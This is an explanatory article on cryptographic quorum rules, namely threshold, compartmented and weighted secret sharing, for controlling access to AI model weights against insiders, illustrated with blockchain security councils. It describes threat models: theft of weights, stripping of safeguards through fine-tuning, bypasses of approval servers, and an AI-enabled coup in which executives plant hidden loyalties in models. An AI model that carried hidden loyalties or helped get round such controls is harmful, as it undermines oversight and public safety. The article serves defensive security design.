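# Quorum rules that require approval from distinct constituencies for access to AI model weights

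## Background: model weights, shared keys and the insider problem

A quorum rule for AI model weights keeps the file containing a trained AI model locked until several people, named in advance, agree to open it. The simplest version requires only a set number of keyholders, such as any three of nine. Other versions also require certain kinds of keyholders, for example at least one company director, one employee and one outsider, or give some keyholders more say than others. Researchers have written very little about such rules for AI weights, and no frontier developer (a company that trains models at the leading edge of capability) appears to have said publicly that it uses one. Most knowledge of how these rules behave comes from cryptography, where researchers have worked since the 1970s on sharing a key among parties who do not fully trust each other, and from institutions that guard other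 kinds of key.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

The weights of a model are the numbers set by training. A large language model turns a question into an answer through billions of multiplications and additions, and the weights are, roughly, what it multiplies by. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, compares costs to explain why a thief would want the weights. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. They also need the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but they may be able to infer it from the weights.

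Weights are also unusual among a developer's secrets because the developer can lock them up. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which sit in code, documents and researchers' heads, and which leak in conversation. Weights are a discrete file, terabytes in size for a frontier model, and a company can keep every copy on servers it controls. A quorum rule depends on this because it needs a single object to restrict access to.

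A developer that serves its model over the internet can monitor traffic, filter requests and close accounts. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Neither protection survives the loss of the weights. The evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), users can trivially disable safety tools supplied with such a model, and enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) undoes the safeguards inside any model. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards, and tamper-resistant training can only make this more laborious. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of a closed model's safeguards are in its weights, so anyone who obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

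The developer cannot undo the loss either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that once people have downloaded a model, no one can monitor its use centrally or retract it. That describes deliberate releases, but a developer has no more control over stolen weights, and a thief has fewer reasons for restraint than a company with a reputation and a legal department. It is less clear how often this happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are consistent only if a leak does not count as a theft.

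### From the weights to the key

Encryption reduces what a developer must guard from terabytes of model weights to a key that can be as short as 32 bytes. RAND describes five levels of security for weights, a scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use in 2026. At the second level, developers encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit strength and keep the keys in a key management system, a service that stores them in protected form and requires authentication before anyone can use them. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key, so control of the model depends on control of the key.

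Encryption protects the weights only while no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. RAND warns that less secure spare copies defeat otherwise thorough protection. A conventional computer must also decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so control of the key determines who can open the file but does much less to limit what people do with a model that is already running.

Someone still has to protect the 32-byte key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir explained why this is difficult in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). If the key is encrypted with a second key, the second key needs protection too. Keeping the key in one well-guarded place is the most secure option, but a single breakdown, death or act of sabotage can then destroy it. Extra copies protect against accidents, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

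### Insiders, including the most senior

Anyone who looks after the key can also misuse it. RAND's second level does not address insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The third level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. It limits the ability to copy the weights to 20 people and requires several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve each full copy. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

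The requirement for an executive is already a rudimentary constituency rule, because it specifies a role as well as a number. It also assumes that the executive is on the side of security, which RAND's own catalogue of attacks gives some reason to doubt. The catalogue includes "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate, perhaps for payment. The experts' pooled estimate was that a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states would have a better than 80 per cent chance of succeeding this way against an arbitrary target. For criminal syndicates and similar groups, the estimate was 60 to 80 per cent for bribery and the same for extortion. These figures are rounded averages of opinion, and nobody has measured the frequencies. Perhaps more instructive is RAND's account of how recruiters can hide who they work for and fit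 the story to the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, might be told about a plan to slow it down.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. It treats the leaders of AI companies, alongside heads of state and military officials, as the main danger. Even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that outperform human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could replace these soldiers and officials and obey one person. The head of an AI company could also build hidden loyalties into systems that an army later deploys, or restrict the strongest capabilities to a small group.

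Several of these routes depend on privileged access to a model. The version a company sells has guardrails, meaning training and monitoring that in principle stop it from helping with a coup, but a version without them would help. Forethought argues that senior executives might have or demand the permissions needed to access such a version, or to tamper with the next one during training. Ordinary corporate security offers little protection against this because it works under management's direction and is meant to stop outsiders and subordinates. Forethought therefore concludes that security has to hold against even the most senior insiders.

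Forethought gives half a sentence to the proposal relevant to quorum rules. It says a project could restrict guardrail-free models to interfaces that log and monitor their use, or "could require multi-party permissions". In a footnote, it adds that restricting access this way would also need strong weight security, and refers to RAND. It also suggests that companies could avoid training guardrail-free models at all, split development between teams, have several people review all code, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places to reveal tampering. It concedes that two people might conspire despite code review. For a hypothetical single national AI project, it suggests that especially high-stakes decisions could need approval from several people in top positions, or from the legislature.

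Forethought does not specify how many parties must give permission, who they should be, or who may replace them. It also does not say whether software or cryptography should enforce the requirement, or what happens if the parties refuse or cannot be found. The most serious gap is who the parties should be, because three people who all owe their jobs to the chief executive would still count as "multi-party". Elsewhere, Forethought lists who should learn about a model's capabilities and safeguards: employees, government officials, legislators from all major political parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. This is close to a list of constituencies, but the people on it would receive information without holding keys.

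Forethought accepts that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first abolish many of the safeguards it proposes. It argues, however, that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if the means were already available, and that a safeguard is harder to remove when other powerful people would lose by its removal. This argument seems reasonable for a quorum, which turns a private decision into a request that other people hear about. Fine-tuning is a harder problem, because technical staff routinely retrain models for research, and someone with that access could produce a guardrail-free version without asking for the key.

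The coup scenario also assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published. But the case for guarding against insiders does not depend on that scenario. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) names insiders as one of the two main threats from models that companies use internally, because employees and contractors with privileged access may misuse or steal them. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers publicly commit to securing their weights against insiders, while others make no public security commitment. Forethought adds that an insider's rank matters.

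### Splitting the key

Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every possible group of five, there must be a padlock that none of them can open, so the cabinet needs 462 padlocks and each scientist needs 252 keys. This would work, but it is too cumbersome to be practical.

His own solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *m* points determine a polynomial of degree *m* − 1. To share a secret among *n* people so that any *m* of them can recover it, a dealer (the person or machine that issues the shares) picks a random polynomial of that degree whose value at zero is the secret. Each keyholder receives the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any *m* keyholders can then reconstruct the polynomial and read off the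 secret. Cryptographers call this a threshold scheme.

A toy version of "any 3 of 9" shows the arithmetic. Let the secret be 7 and do every sum modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13, much as a clock face keeps only the remainder after division by 12. The modulus has to be a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of keyholders. The dealer draws two random coefficients, say 2 and 5, and forms

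q(x) = 7 + 2x + 5x² (mod 13)

Each keyholder gets the remainder when q, evaluated at the keyholder's number, is divided by 13. Keyholder 1 gets 1 because q(1) = 14, keyholder 2 gets 5 because q(2) = 31, and keyholder 3 gets 6 because q(3) = 58. Keyholders 4 to 9 get 4, 12, 4, 6, 5 and 1. Some values repeat, but no two shares are the same because each share also includes the keyholder's number. The dealer then erases the polynomial and the secret.

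When keyholders 1, 2 and 3 meet, standard interpolation gives them the value at zero:

q(0) = 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3) = 3 − 15 + 6 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13

Now suppose that only keyholders 1 and 2 meet. They can work out from the same formula that the secret equals the third share plus 1. But the third share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 12, so the secret is too. The two shares contain no information about the secret, so a faster computer would not help. The same reasoning applies to a real key, which is a 256-bit number rather than a number below 13.

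Shamir also points out that the dealer can change the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. This is called resharing, and it matters whenever a keyholder leaves. Old and new shares do not combine, so a thief who steals one share before resharing and two after it cannot use all three together.

### The approval service

Companies more often enforce joint approval through a server that holds the key or has access to it. Authorised people send the server signed approvals, and once it has enough, it releases the key or performs the operation. Unlike in a threshold scheme, the complete key exists on the server the whole time, and the rule is software that somebody administers. The two look the same from outside, since in both cases three people approve and the weights are unlocked.

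Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques electronically and requires three executives to approve each signature. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. The signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The device contains no secret between signatures, so a burglar who takes it apart then learns nothing, whereas one who takes apart an approval service may find the key.

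A threshold scheme protects considerably better against a senior insider than an approval rule enforced by a server, because no administrator can supply a missing share. With a server-enforced rule, an executive who can give orders to the server's administrator may be able to have the rule changed, or the key read out directly, without involving the approvers. RAND identifies the same weakness in the joint approval of security-sensitive code, and lists the bypasses that a company must close: a "force submit" button, direct access to the files, and software vulnerabilities.

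Secret sharing also has a weakness. Some device has to combine the shares to rebuild the key, and if it secretly keeps a copy, that copy can be used without a quorum. Shamir's signing machine needs protection against tampering, though not against inspection. An approval service is also more flexible than secret sharing. It can impose a waiting period, keep a log, and apply any rule a programmer can write, including rules about who the approvers are. A company could combine the two, using shares to hold the key and a service to manage requests. Forethought's "multi-party permissions" could mean either approach.

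### Capture, lockout and a roster of nine

An access rule specifies which groups can open the weights, whichever mechanism enforces it. A group that can open them is an authorised set. A blocking set is a group whose absence or refusal leaves no authorised set among everyone else. Under an *m*-of-*n* threshold rule, any *m* people form an authorised set and any *n* − *m* + 1 people form a blocking set, regardless of who they are.

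Each kind of set corresponds to a way for the rule to fail. Capture happens when one person or clique gains control of an authorised set, through loyalty, money, threats or stolen shares. Lockout happens when nobody can assemble an authorised set despite a legitimate need for access. Lockout can be permanent. For its highest security level, RAND recommends having no other way to retrieve a key, so that losing the key means losing the data for good.

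Suppose a developer appoints nine keyholders: three directors (members of the company's board, possibly including the chief executive), three staff members and three outsiders with no position in the company. Each holds one share of the key. The table shows how different thresholds would work with this group.

| Rule | Fewest people who can open the weights | Fewest absences that cause lockout | Can the three directors open them alone? | Must every constituency take part? |
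|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Any 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| Any 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | No | No |
| Any 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | No | Yes |

The second and third columns always add up to ten, so each step that makes capture harder makes lockout easier by the same amount. Shamir favours the middle of the range. If any 5 of 9 shares can rebuild the key, the company can still rebuild it after losing four shares, and thieves cannot rebuild it even if they copy four of the remaining five.

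Under an "any 3 of 9" rule, the three directors among the nine holders can reconstruct the key without any employee or outsider knowing. If they hold the first three shares of the toy example, they compute 3 − 15 + 6 to get the key. Only 27 of the 84 possible trios contain one person from each constituency. Against the threat that Forethought describes, the rule's only protection is that the people at the top must agree with one another.

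Raising the threshold helps only gradually. At a threshold of four, the three directors need one more person, who can be an employee of the company they run. At six, directors and staff can still use the key without any outsider. Only at seven does every constituency have to take part, because each has three members and a group of seven leaves out two people. But the company must then gather seven people each time it needs the key, and any three of the nine can block its use. A rule that only counts people cannot instead require one director, one employee and one outsider, which would take three people.

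## Rules that require a share from every constituency

A constituency rule can require exactly those three people. It sets a minimum number of shares for each group of keyholders, so extra directors cannot make up for a missing outsider. Cryptographers have studied such rules for more than thirty years. The closest working examples protect the software of blockchain networks rather than AI models.

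### Which sets the rule allows

Cryptographers call the groups compartments. Chintamani, Paul and Sa (2025), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Compartmented Secret Sharing Schemes Using Elliptic Curves*, define the rule with a minimum tᵢ for each compartment Uᵢ and a minimum t for everyone together, where t is at least the sum of the tᵢ. A set V of keyholders is authorised when

|V ∩ Uᵢ| ≥ tᵢ for every i, and |V| ≥ t

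The first condition counts the members of V in each group, and the second counts all members of V. If t equals the sum of the group minimums, meeting the first condition also meets the second. If t is larger, the additional people can come from any group.

The table compares two constituency rules with three plain thresholds for the roster of nine. A smallest authorised set is one that is no longer authorised if any member leaves.

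| Rule | Smallest authorised sets | People in each | Smallest blocking sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 84 | 3 | Any 7 people |
| One from each constituency | 27 | 3 | All 3 members of one constituency |
| Any 5 of 9 | 126 | 5 | Any 5 people |
| 5 of 9, with at least one from each constituency | 108 | 5 | All 3 members of one constituency |
| Any 7 of 9 | 36 | 7 | Any 3 people |

The 27 sets come from choosing one of the three people in each of the three constituencies. There are 126 possible groups of five, and 18 of them leave out a constituency, which leaves 108. Six of those 18 have no outsiders, because there are six ways to choose five people from the six directors and staff. Each of the other two constituencies is also missing from six groups.

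Requiring one person from each constituency stops the three directors from opening the weights alone. It also means that three absences can lock the company out, compared with seven under "any 3 of 9". This happens only when the three absentees make up a whole constituency, which is the case for three of the 84 possible combinations of three keyholders. Under "any 7 of 9", all 84 combinations cause a lockout. How much this difference matters depends on how often all the members of one constituency are absent at the same time.

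*Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn, 2009) gives a general formula for the blocking sets. Suppose there are n keyholders, of whom t must approve, and constituency i has nᵢ members, of whom tᵢ must approve. A set can block access if it contains at least n − t + 1 people overall, or at least nᵢ − tᵢ + 1 people from any one constituency. Under the rule that requires five people, any five keyholders can block access, and so can all three members of a constituency. If the company required two outsiders instead of one, any two outsiders could block. The trade-off between capture and lockout therefore exists inside each constituency too, because requiring one more outsider forces a clique to recruit one more but also reduces by one the number of absent outsiders the company can tolerate.

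Three directors who act together need to recruit one employee and one outsider whether or not the rule sets a minimum total of five shares, because they supply three of the five themselves. The minimum mainly hinders a director acting alone, who has to find four other people instead of two.

Tassa and Dyn introduced a variant that deals with this problem by capping how many members of each constituency count towards the total. If the total is still five but at most two people per constituency count, three directors count as only two and need three people from the other constituencies. The cap leaves 81 smallest authorised sets, because it removes the 27 that consist of a whole constituency and one person from each of the others. It also means that more combinations of absences can block access. If two directors and two employees are absent, the remaining five people include every constituency,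 but only four of them count.

Caps do not always guarantee that every group takes part. If access requires four approvals and at most two can come from any one group, two directors and two employees could access the weights without any outsider. Tassa and Dyn describe minimums as a way to keep weak groups from being left out, and caps as a way to keep strong groups from dominating. A developer worried about its own leadership has reason to want both minimums and caps.

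### Splitting the key among the constituencies

To build a constituency rule, the dealer splits the key into summands (numbers that add up to the key), one per constituency, then shares each summand among that constituency's members. In a small example, the key is 11, all sums are modulo 17, and the company wants to require one director, one employee and two outsiders.

The dealer first draws random summands for two of the groups, say 5 for the directors and 9 for the staff. The outsiders' summand has to make up the difference:

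11 − 5 − 9 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17

The three summands 5, 9 and 14 add up to 28, which is 11 modulo 17.

Next, the dealer shares each summand. One director is enough, so every director receives 5, and every employee receives 9 for the same reason. For the outsiders, the dealer uses Shamir's method with a threshold of two, which requires a straight line that equals 14 at x = 0. With a random slope of 3, the line is 14 + 3x. Its values at 1, 2 and 3 are 17, 20 and 23, which reduce modulo 17 to 0, 3 and 6, and each of the three outsiders receives one of these. The dealer then erases everything else.

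To open the weights, a director supplies 5 and an employee supplies 9. If outsiders 1 and 2 take part, they extend their line back to zero:

2 × 0 − 3 = −3, which is 14 modulo 17

Adding the three summands gives the key.

Suppose that all three directors, all three employees and outsider 3 try to open the weights without the other two outsiders. They know that the key is 5 + 9 + s, where s is the outsiders' summand. They also know that the outsiders' line has the value 6 at x = 3, but not its slope. The 17 possible slopes are equally likely and each gives a different value of s, so the key is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, and the seven know no more about it than a stranger does. Under an "any 7 of 9" rule, the same seven people could have opened the weights.

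With a real key, each keyholder stores one number as long as the key, just as in Shamir's original scheme.

In this construction, the directors all hold the same number, so a thief can obtain their summand by robbing any one of them. The number also does not reveal which director used it, so a company that wants to know who took part has to record that separately. If a keyholder enters a wrong number, the result is a wrong key, and the arithmetic does not identify who submitted the false share. Chintamani and colleagues address this by having the dealer publish an encrypted version of every share, which anyone can use to check what a keyholder submits. Unlike the simple construction, their scheme is secure only as long as a particular mathematical problem remains hard to solve.

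A constituency can also consist of one person. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (Schillinger and Schindelhauer, 2019) calls that person's share "crucial" because nobody can recover the key without it. The dealer adds a random number to the key, gives the random number to the indispensable person and splits the sum into shares for everyone else. This could enforce RAND's requirement that a key executive approve each full copy of the weights, but the executive could also lock everyone out by refusing, resigning or losing the number.

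### Adding a minimum total

A rule such as "5 of 9, with at least one from each constituency" imposes two tests, and the dealer can enforce both by adding one more split. With the same key of 11, the dealer draws a random number, say 3, and writes 11 as 3 + 8. The dealer splits the 3 into three summands as before, so that recovering it requires one person from each constituency, and shares the 8 under a plain "any 5 of 9" threshold, using fresh random numbers. Each keyholder has two numbers, one for each test.

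Three directors and two employees can recover the 8 because there are five of them. But they have no outsider, so the other part could be any number from 0 to 16. The key is 8 plus that unknown number, so it could be anything too. One director, one employee and one outsider can recover the 3, but their three shares contain no information about the part that takes five people, so again every key is equally likely. A group that has fewer than five people and is missing a constituency can recover neither part, and it also learns nothing about the key.

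Splitting the key into two parts requires only 18 shares, two for each person. Schillinger and Schindelhauer describe an older method that can implement any list of authorised sets by giving each keyholder a separate share for every minimal authorised set that includes them. For the 108 sets here, the dealer would have to issue 540 shares, 60 to each person.

Schemes that need only one number per person have existed for decades. Chintamani and colleagues trace constituency rules to the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who introduced a scheme in 1990. Tassa and Dyn credit the original definition to Ernest Brickell, whose scheme already gave each keyholder a single share no longer than the secret. As Schillinger and Schindelhauer present it, Simmons's scheme first divides the key among the constituencies with Shamir's method, then divides each piece among that constituency's members. A rule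 can therefore require, say, any two of three constituencies. Such a rule would still work if a whole constituency were lost, but it would also let directors and staff proceed without outsiders.

Brickell's scheme assigns each keyholder a public list of numbers and uses it to calculate that person's secret share. The dealer must choose the lists so that every authorised set can recover the key and no other set can. Brickell proved that suitable lists exist, but the dealer must check that the chosen ones work. For the roster of nine with a minimum total of five, this means checking the 108 smallest authorised sets and the 84 largest unauthorised ones.

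Tassa and Dyn's scheme makes the check unnecessary. It replaces Shamir's curve with a polynomial in two variables, places each constituency on its own line in a plane and gives each keyholder a random position on that line. They prove that random positions almost always work. For the roster of nine, the chance of failure is at most 252 times a constant, divided by the number of possible keys, so the chance is effectively zero with a 256-bit key.

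This saving matters more for a large organisation than for an AI company with nine keyholders. A computer can check 192 sets almost instantly, and a second 32-byte number takes up almost no storage. The double split uses only Shamir's method and addition, and it works for every choice of random numbers. A company that has to explain its safeguards to directors and outside auditors would probably do better with the double split, because they can follow how it works.

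### Why a senior share should not replace a junior one

Hierarchical rules resemble constituency rules but give some keyholders a higher rank. Schillinger and Schindelhauer illustrate them with a company vault whose codes belong to the owner, three managers and three shift leaders. Opening it takes three codes, at least one from the owner or a manager. Two managers and a shift leader can open the vault, and so can three managers, but three shift leaders cannot. A manager's code can replace a shift leader's, but not the reverse.

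One way to build such a rule, which Tassa developed in earlier work, is to give junior keyholders values of a polynomial's derivative. In the first toy example, the polynomial was 7 + 2x + 5x² and the secret was 7. The polynomial's derivative, 2 + 10x, does not contain the 7, so junior keyholders cannot recover the secret on their own, no matter how many of them combine their shares. They need at least one senior keyholder, whose share still depends on the 7.

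A rule that ranks constituencies is useful to a company that worries about junior employees accessing model weights without supervision, but the weights also need protection from people at the top. Suppose a company has three directors, three staff and three outsiders, ranked in that order. It requires approval from three people, including at least one director and at least two people who are directors or staff. This rule produces 55 smallest authorised sets. Only 27 of them contain all three constituencies, and one consists of the three directors. A director or staff member can always take an outsider's place, so the outsiders cannot block access even if all three refuse.

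Ranking the outsiders highest would only reverse the problem, since three outsiders could then open the weights without anyone from the company. A constituency rule avoids this because one group's approval cannot replace another's. Ranks could still be useful within a constituency, for example if the outsiders trusted one member to stand in for any of the others.

### Choosing the roster so that a plain threshold is enough

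A company can also make each constituency's approval necessary without changing the cryptography. For the roster of nine, requiring approval from any seven members does this. In general, under a threshold of m out of n, a constituency can block access if it has at least n − m + 1 members.

Some rollups, which are networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, rely on this principle. A rollup processes transactions on its own computers and records the results on Ethereum, where software checks them. Because this software may contain bugs, rollups usually have a security council, a group of keyholders who can override or replace it. A dishonest council could use this power to take users' money, so it matters whether the company that runs the rollup can control the council.

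The council's rule is normally written into a multisig, a program on the blockchain that acts once enough of the listed keys have signed. A multisig is an approval service rather than secret sharing, because nobody rebuilds a key. Unlike with a company's own approval server, anyone can inspect the rule and no single administrator can quietly change it.

*Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, sets out three stages of independence from such councils. It would let a rollup at Stage 1 keep a council that can override the software if the council has at least eight members and at least 75 per cent of them must agree to a decision. Enough members to block a decision must also come from outside the organisation running the rollup. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) restates the requirement as at least 6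 of 8 signatures, with at least three members from outside that organisation.

An override needs six signatures from a council of eight. If three members are outsiders, the organisation has only five signatures of its own, so at least one outsider must sign. This is equivalent to a constituency rule that requires six signatures in total and at least one from an outsider, although the program only has to count signatures. The outsiders can block an override only if all three refuse, so if the organisation's five members agree, they have to persuade just one outsider.

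Under a plain threshold, it is hard to compose a roster that makes several constituencies indispensable. If the threshold is exactly 75 per cent, each indispensable constituency must contain more than a quarter of the keyholders, so there can be at most three. On a council of eight there can be only two, because each needs three members. A plain threshold also guarantees only one person from a constituency that is just large enough to block. To guarantee two outsiders, the roster of nine would need a threshold of eight, and any two absences would then cause a lockout. A constituency rule could require two outsiders, one director and one employee with only four people present.

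The arrangement can also stop working without anyone changing the threshold. If a director takes over an outsider's seat on the roster of nine, four directors and three employees can reach seven without the two remaining outsiders. But plain thresholds are simple and need no special scheme. They suit a company that has two or three constituencies, rarely accesses the weights and would want a large majority to agree anyway.

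### Base's council

Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, shows how a constituency rule can look like a plain threshold. When Base announced in April 2025 that it had reached Stage 1, its council had ten independent members. Upgrades needed 75 per cent approval from the council, Base and Optimism (another rollup project) combined. By February 2026, according to Base's description of the council, it had eleven independent members plus Coinbase, and upgrades needed approval from 9 of the 12. Base says Stage 1 requires, among other things, a group outside the operator that can block upgrades, and the eleven outside members easily meet that requirement.

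The program on the blockchain enforces a stricter rule than "9 of 12." *Base Chain*, a profile by L2BEAT, a research group that assesses rollups, describes two multisigs that must both approve each upgrade. One requires 8 of the 11 council members, and the other requires 3 of 6 Coinbase keys. Counting Coinbase as one participant gives nine approvals out of twelve, but a true "9 of 12" rule would also accept nine council members without Coinbase. Base's rule rejects the 55 combinations that leave Coinbase out, of the 220 ways to choose nine participants from twelve.

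In effect, Base has a constituency rule that requires at least eight approvals from the council and one from Coinbase, so neither can upgrade the software without the other. Four council members or Coinbase alone can block an upgrade, whereas under a plain "9 of 12" rule, blocking one would take any four participants. The published figure of 9 of 12 is the correct number of approvals, but it omits Coinbase's veto.

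The rule works in routine use. L2BEAT records that the council approved an upgrade on 22 June 2026, Coinbase approved it on 23 June, and it took effect 43 minutes later. The council's independence from Coinbase is harder to judge. Five of its six member organisations are projects in the Base ecosystem, and two of its five individual members are former Coinbase or Base contributors. Members count as outsiders because they do not work for Coinbase, but several have reasons to stay on good terms with it.

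The rule also covers only some actions. According to L2BEAT, Coinbase can, without asking the council, change the list of machines authorised to produce one of the two kinds of proof that Base accepts. An AI developer would face a similar problem if it required a mixed quorum to decrypt the stored weights but let a single team copy them from the servers that run the model.

Other rollups use one of the two approaches. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes councils at Optimism and Celo that, like Base's, share control of upgrades with a separate body. Optimism requires approval from 10 of 13 council members and the foundation behind the project, while Celo requires approval from 6 of 8 members and the company cLabs. Arbitrum has a single council with a threshold of 9 of 12, and it relies on elections to keep the operator from gaining control, with holders of the network's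 token electing every member. At Taiko, 7 of 9 members can make an emergency upgrade. The Taiko team chose all nine, including employees of Taiko Labs. An emergency upgrade there needs an outsider's signature only if at least three of the nine are outsiders.

The outsider requirement has become less exact. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, the current specification, keeps the minimum of eight members and the 75 per cent threshold, and counts several keys held by one entity as one. But it requires members to be "decentralized and diverse enough" instead of stating how many must come from outside the operator. This leaves room to consider other ties between members, but the requirement can no longer be checked simply by counting outsiders. A developer writing a rule for model weights could set a minimum number of outsiders and also require a judgement of how independent they are.

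### Objections that secret sharing cannot enforce

Secret sharing, with or without a constituency rule, cannot enforce the condition "unless someone objects". Tassa and Dyn's definition of an access structure requires that an authorised set remain authorised when more people join it. In practice, if five people have enough shares to rebuild the key, they can still rebuild it after a sixth person objects, because they do not need the sixth person's share. The same is true under the caps described above, where a third director adds nothing to the count but does not invalidate the shares already there.

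A keyholder can object only by withholding a share, which blocks access only if the others cannot meet the quorum without it. When the rule requires a share from one outsider, one outsider's objection fails as soon as another agrees to take part. The company could give every outsider a veto by requiring shares from all three, but then a lost share or an unanswered phone call would block access just as a deliberate refusal would.

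An approval service can treat silence and objection differently. For Taiko's standard upgrades, five of the nine council members approve a proposal, and token holders can then veto it during a waiting period. The delay works because a program carries out the upgrade, and the five members cannot carry it out themselves before the period ends. The same delay would not restrain keyholders who have rebuilt a decryption key, because they can use it immediately.

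## Weighted shares and what they cannot express

A constituency rule treats every director alike and every outsider alike. A company might instead want particular people or bodies, such as its chief executive or an outside safety institute, to count for more. A weighted rule gives each keyholder a number, called a weight, and opens the model to any group whose weights add up to a fixed quota. (A keyholder's weight has nothing to do with the model weights in the locked file.) Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, write such a rule as

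[q; w₁, …, wₙ]

where q is the quota and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, none of them negative. A set of keyholders is authorised exactly when its weights sum to q or more. "Any 5 of 9" is the special case in which all nine weights are 1 and the quota is 5. If W is the total of all the weights, a set can block access when it weighs more than W − q, because everyone else then falls short of the quota.

The simplest way to build a weighted rule is to give some people more than one ordinary share. Suppose the dealer in the "any 3 of 9" toy example gives two of the nine shares to the chief executive and one to each of seven other people. The chief executive then needs only one colleague to recover the secret, while a group without the chief executive needs three people. This is the rule [3; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. But a thief who robs the chief executive now gets two shares instead of one.

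### Why weights cannot require one person from each group

No choice of weights can reproduce the rule "one director, one employee and one outsider". The proof needs only six people: directors D1 and D2, employees S1 and S2, and outsiders O1 and O2.

The rule must accept {D1, S1, O1} and {D2, S2, O2}, so each trio weighs at least q and the six people together weigh at least 2q. Swapping S1 and D2 gives {D1, D2, O1}, which has no employee, and {S1, S2, O2}, which has no director. The rule must reject both, so each weighs less than q and the same six people together weigh less than 2q. Both totals cannot be true, so no choice of weights and q works.

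The proof doesn't move the outsiders, so it also works with only one outsider. It needs just two groups that each have at least two interchangeable members. If only one group has several members, weights can express the rule. With one director, one employee and three outsiders, the rule [7; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1] requires the director, the employee and any one outsider. Adding a second director who can stand in for the first makes the rule impossible to express with weights.

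For the roster of nine, any weights that let one person from each constituency open the model together also let at least one constituency open it alone. Divide the nine people into three trios, each with one person from every constituency. Each trio must weigh at least q to be accepted, so the total weight W is at least 3q. The three constituencies also divide the same nine people into three groups, so at least one constituency must weigh q or more, which is enough to open the model. The company can choose only which constituency has this power.

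A weighted rule can avoid this only by rejecting some of the mixed trios, as "any 7 of 9" does. To make all three constituencies indispensable, it needs a quota q above two thirds of the total weight W, because each constituency must weigh more than W − q.

This is because weights rank people. A heavier keyholder can replace a lighter one in any authorised set. Under a constituency rule, neither a director nor an employee ranks above the other. A group with an employee and an outsider needs a director, not a second employee, while a group with a director and an outsider needs an employee. Hameed and Slinko call a rule "complete" if it ranks every pair of keyholders. A rule is complete exactly when swapping a member of one authorised set for a member of another can never leave both sets unauthorised.

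Every weighted rule passes this swap test, but so do some rules that aren't weighted. One is the ranked rule discussed earlier, which requires three people, including a director and a second person who is a director or employee. It passes because its ranks make it complete. It isn't weighted, because the authorised trios {D1, S1, O1} and {D2, S2, O2} can regroup as {D1, D2}, which has too few people, and {S1, S2, O1, O2}, which has no director. The full test therefore allows any number of authorised sets and any regrouping of their members. If some regrouping leaves every set unauthorised, no weights can express the rule.

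*Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) proves the same limitation for an even smaller rule, which accepts A with B, or C with D, but no other pair. A company might want this rule if it trusted its chief executive only alongside an auditor, and its head of security only alongside a regulator. With weighted shares, each accepted pair must reach the quota, so the heavier member of each pair must hold at least half of it. Those two members can then open the model together, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

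### A veto for a named member

Weights can give a veto to a particular person or body. Hameed and Slinko's example is the United Nations Security Council, where a resolution needs the support of all five permanent members and at least nine of the fifteen members. (In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, which this version leaves out.) Weights reproduce this rule if each permanent member has a weight of 7, each of the other ten has a weight of 1, and the quota is 39. The five permanent members contribute 35, so they need four others. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen have only 28 + 10 = 38.

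The Council's total weight is 45, so W − q is 6, and a weight of 7 is enough for a veto.

The veto belongs to a single named member, such as France. Suppose France had three ambassadors, each with a share, and any one of them could cast France's vote. If each ambassador had a weight of 7, the three together would contribute 21, and a resolution could pass without two of the other permanent members. If they split the 7 equally, a resolution supported by only one of the three would need nine of the ten non-permanent members instead of four. No other weights would work either, because the ambassadors are interchangeable with one another, as are the non-permanent members, so the swap proof applies.

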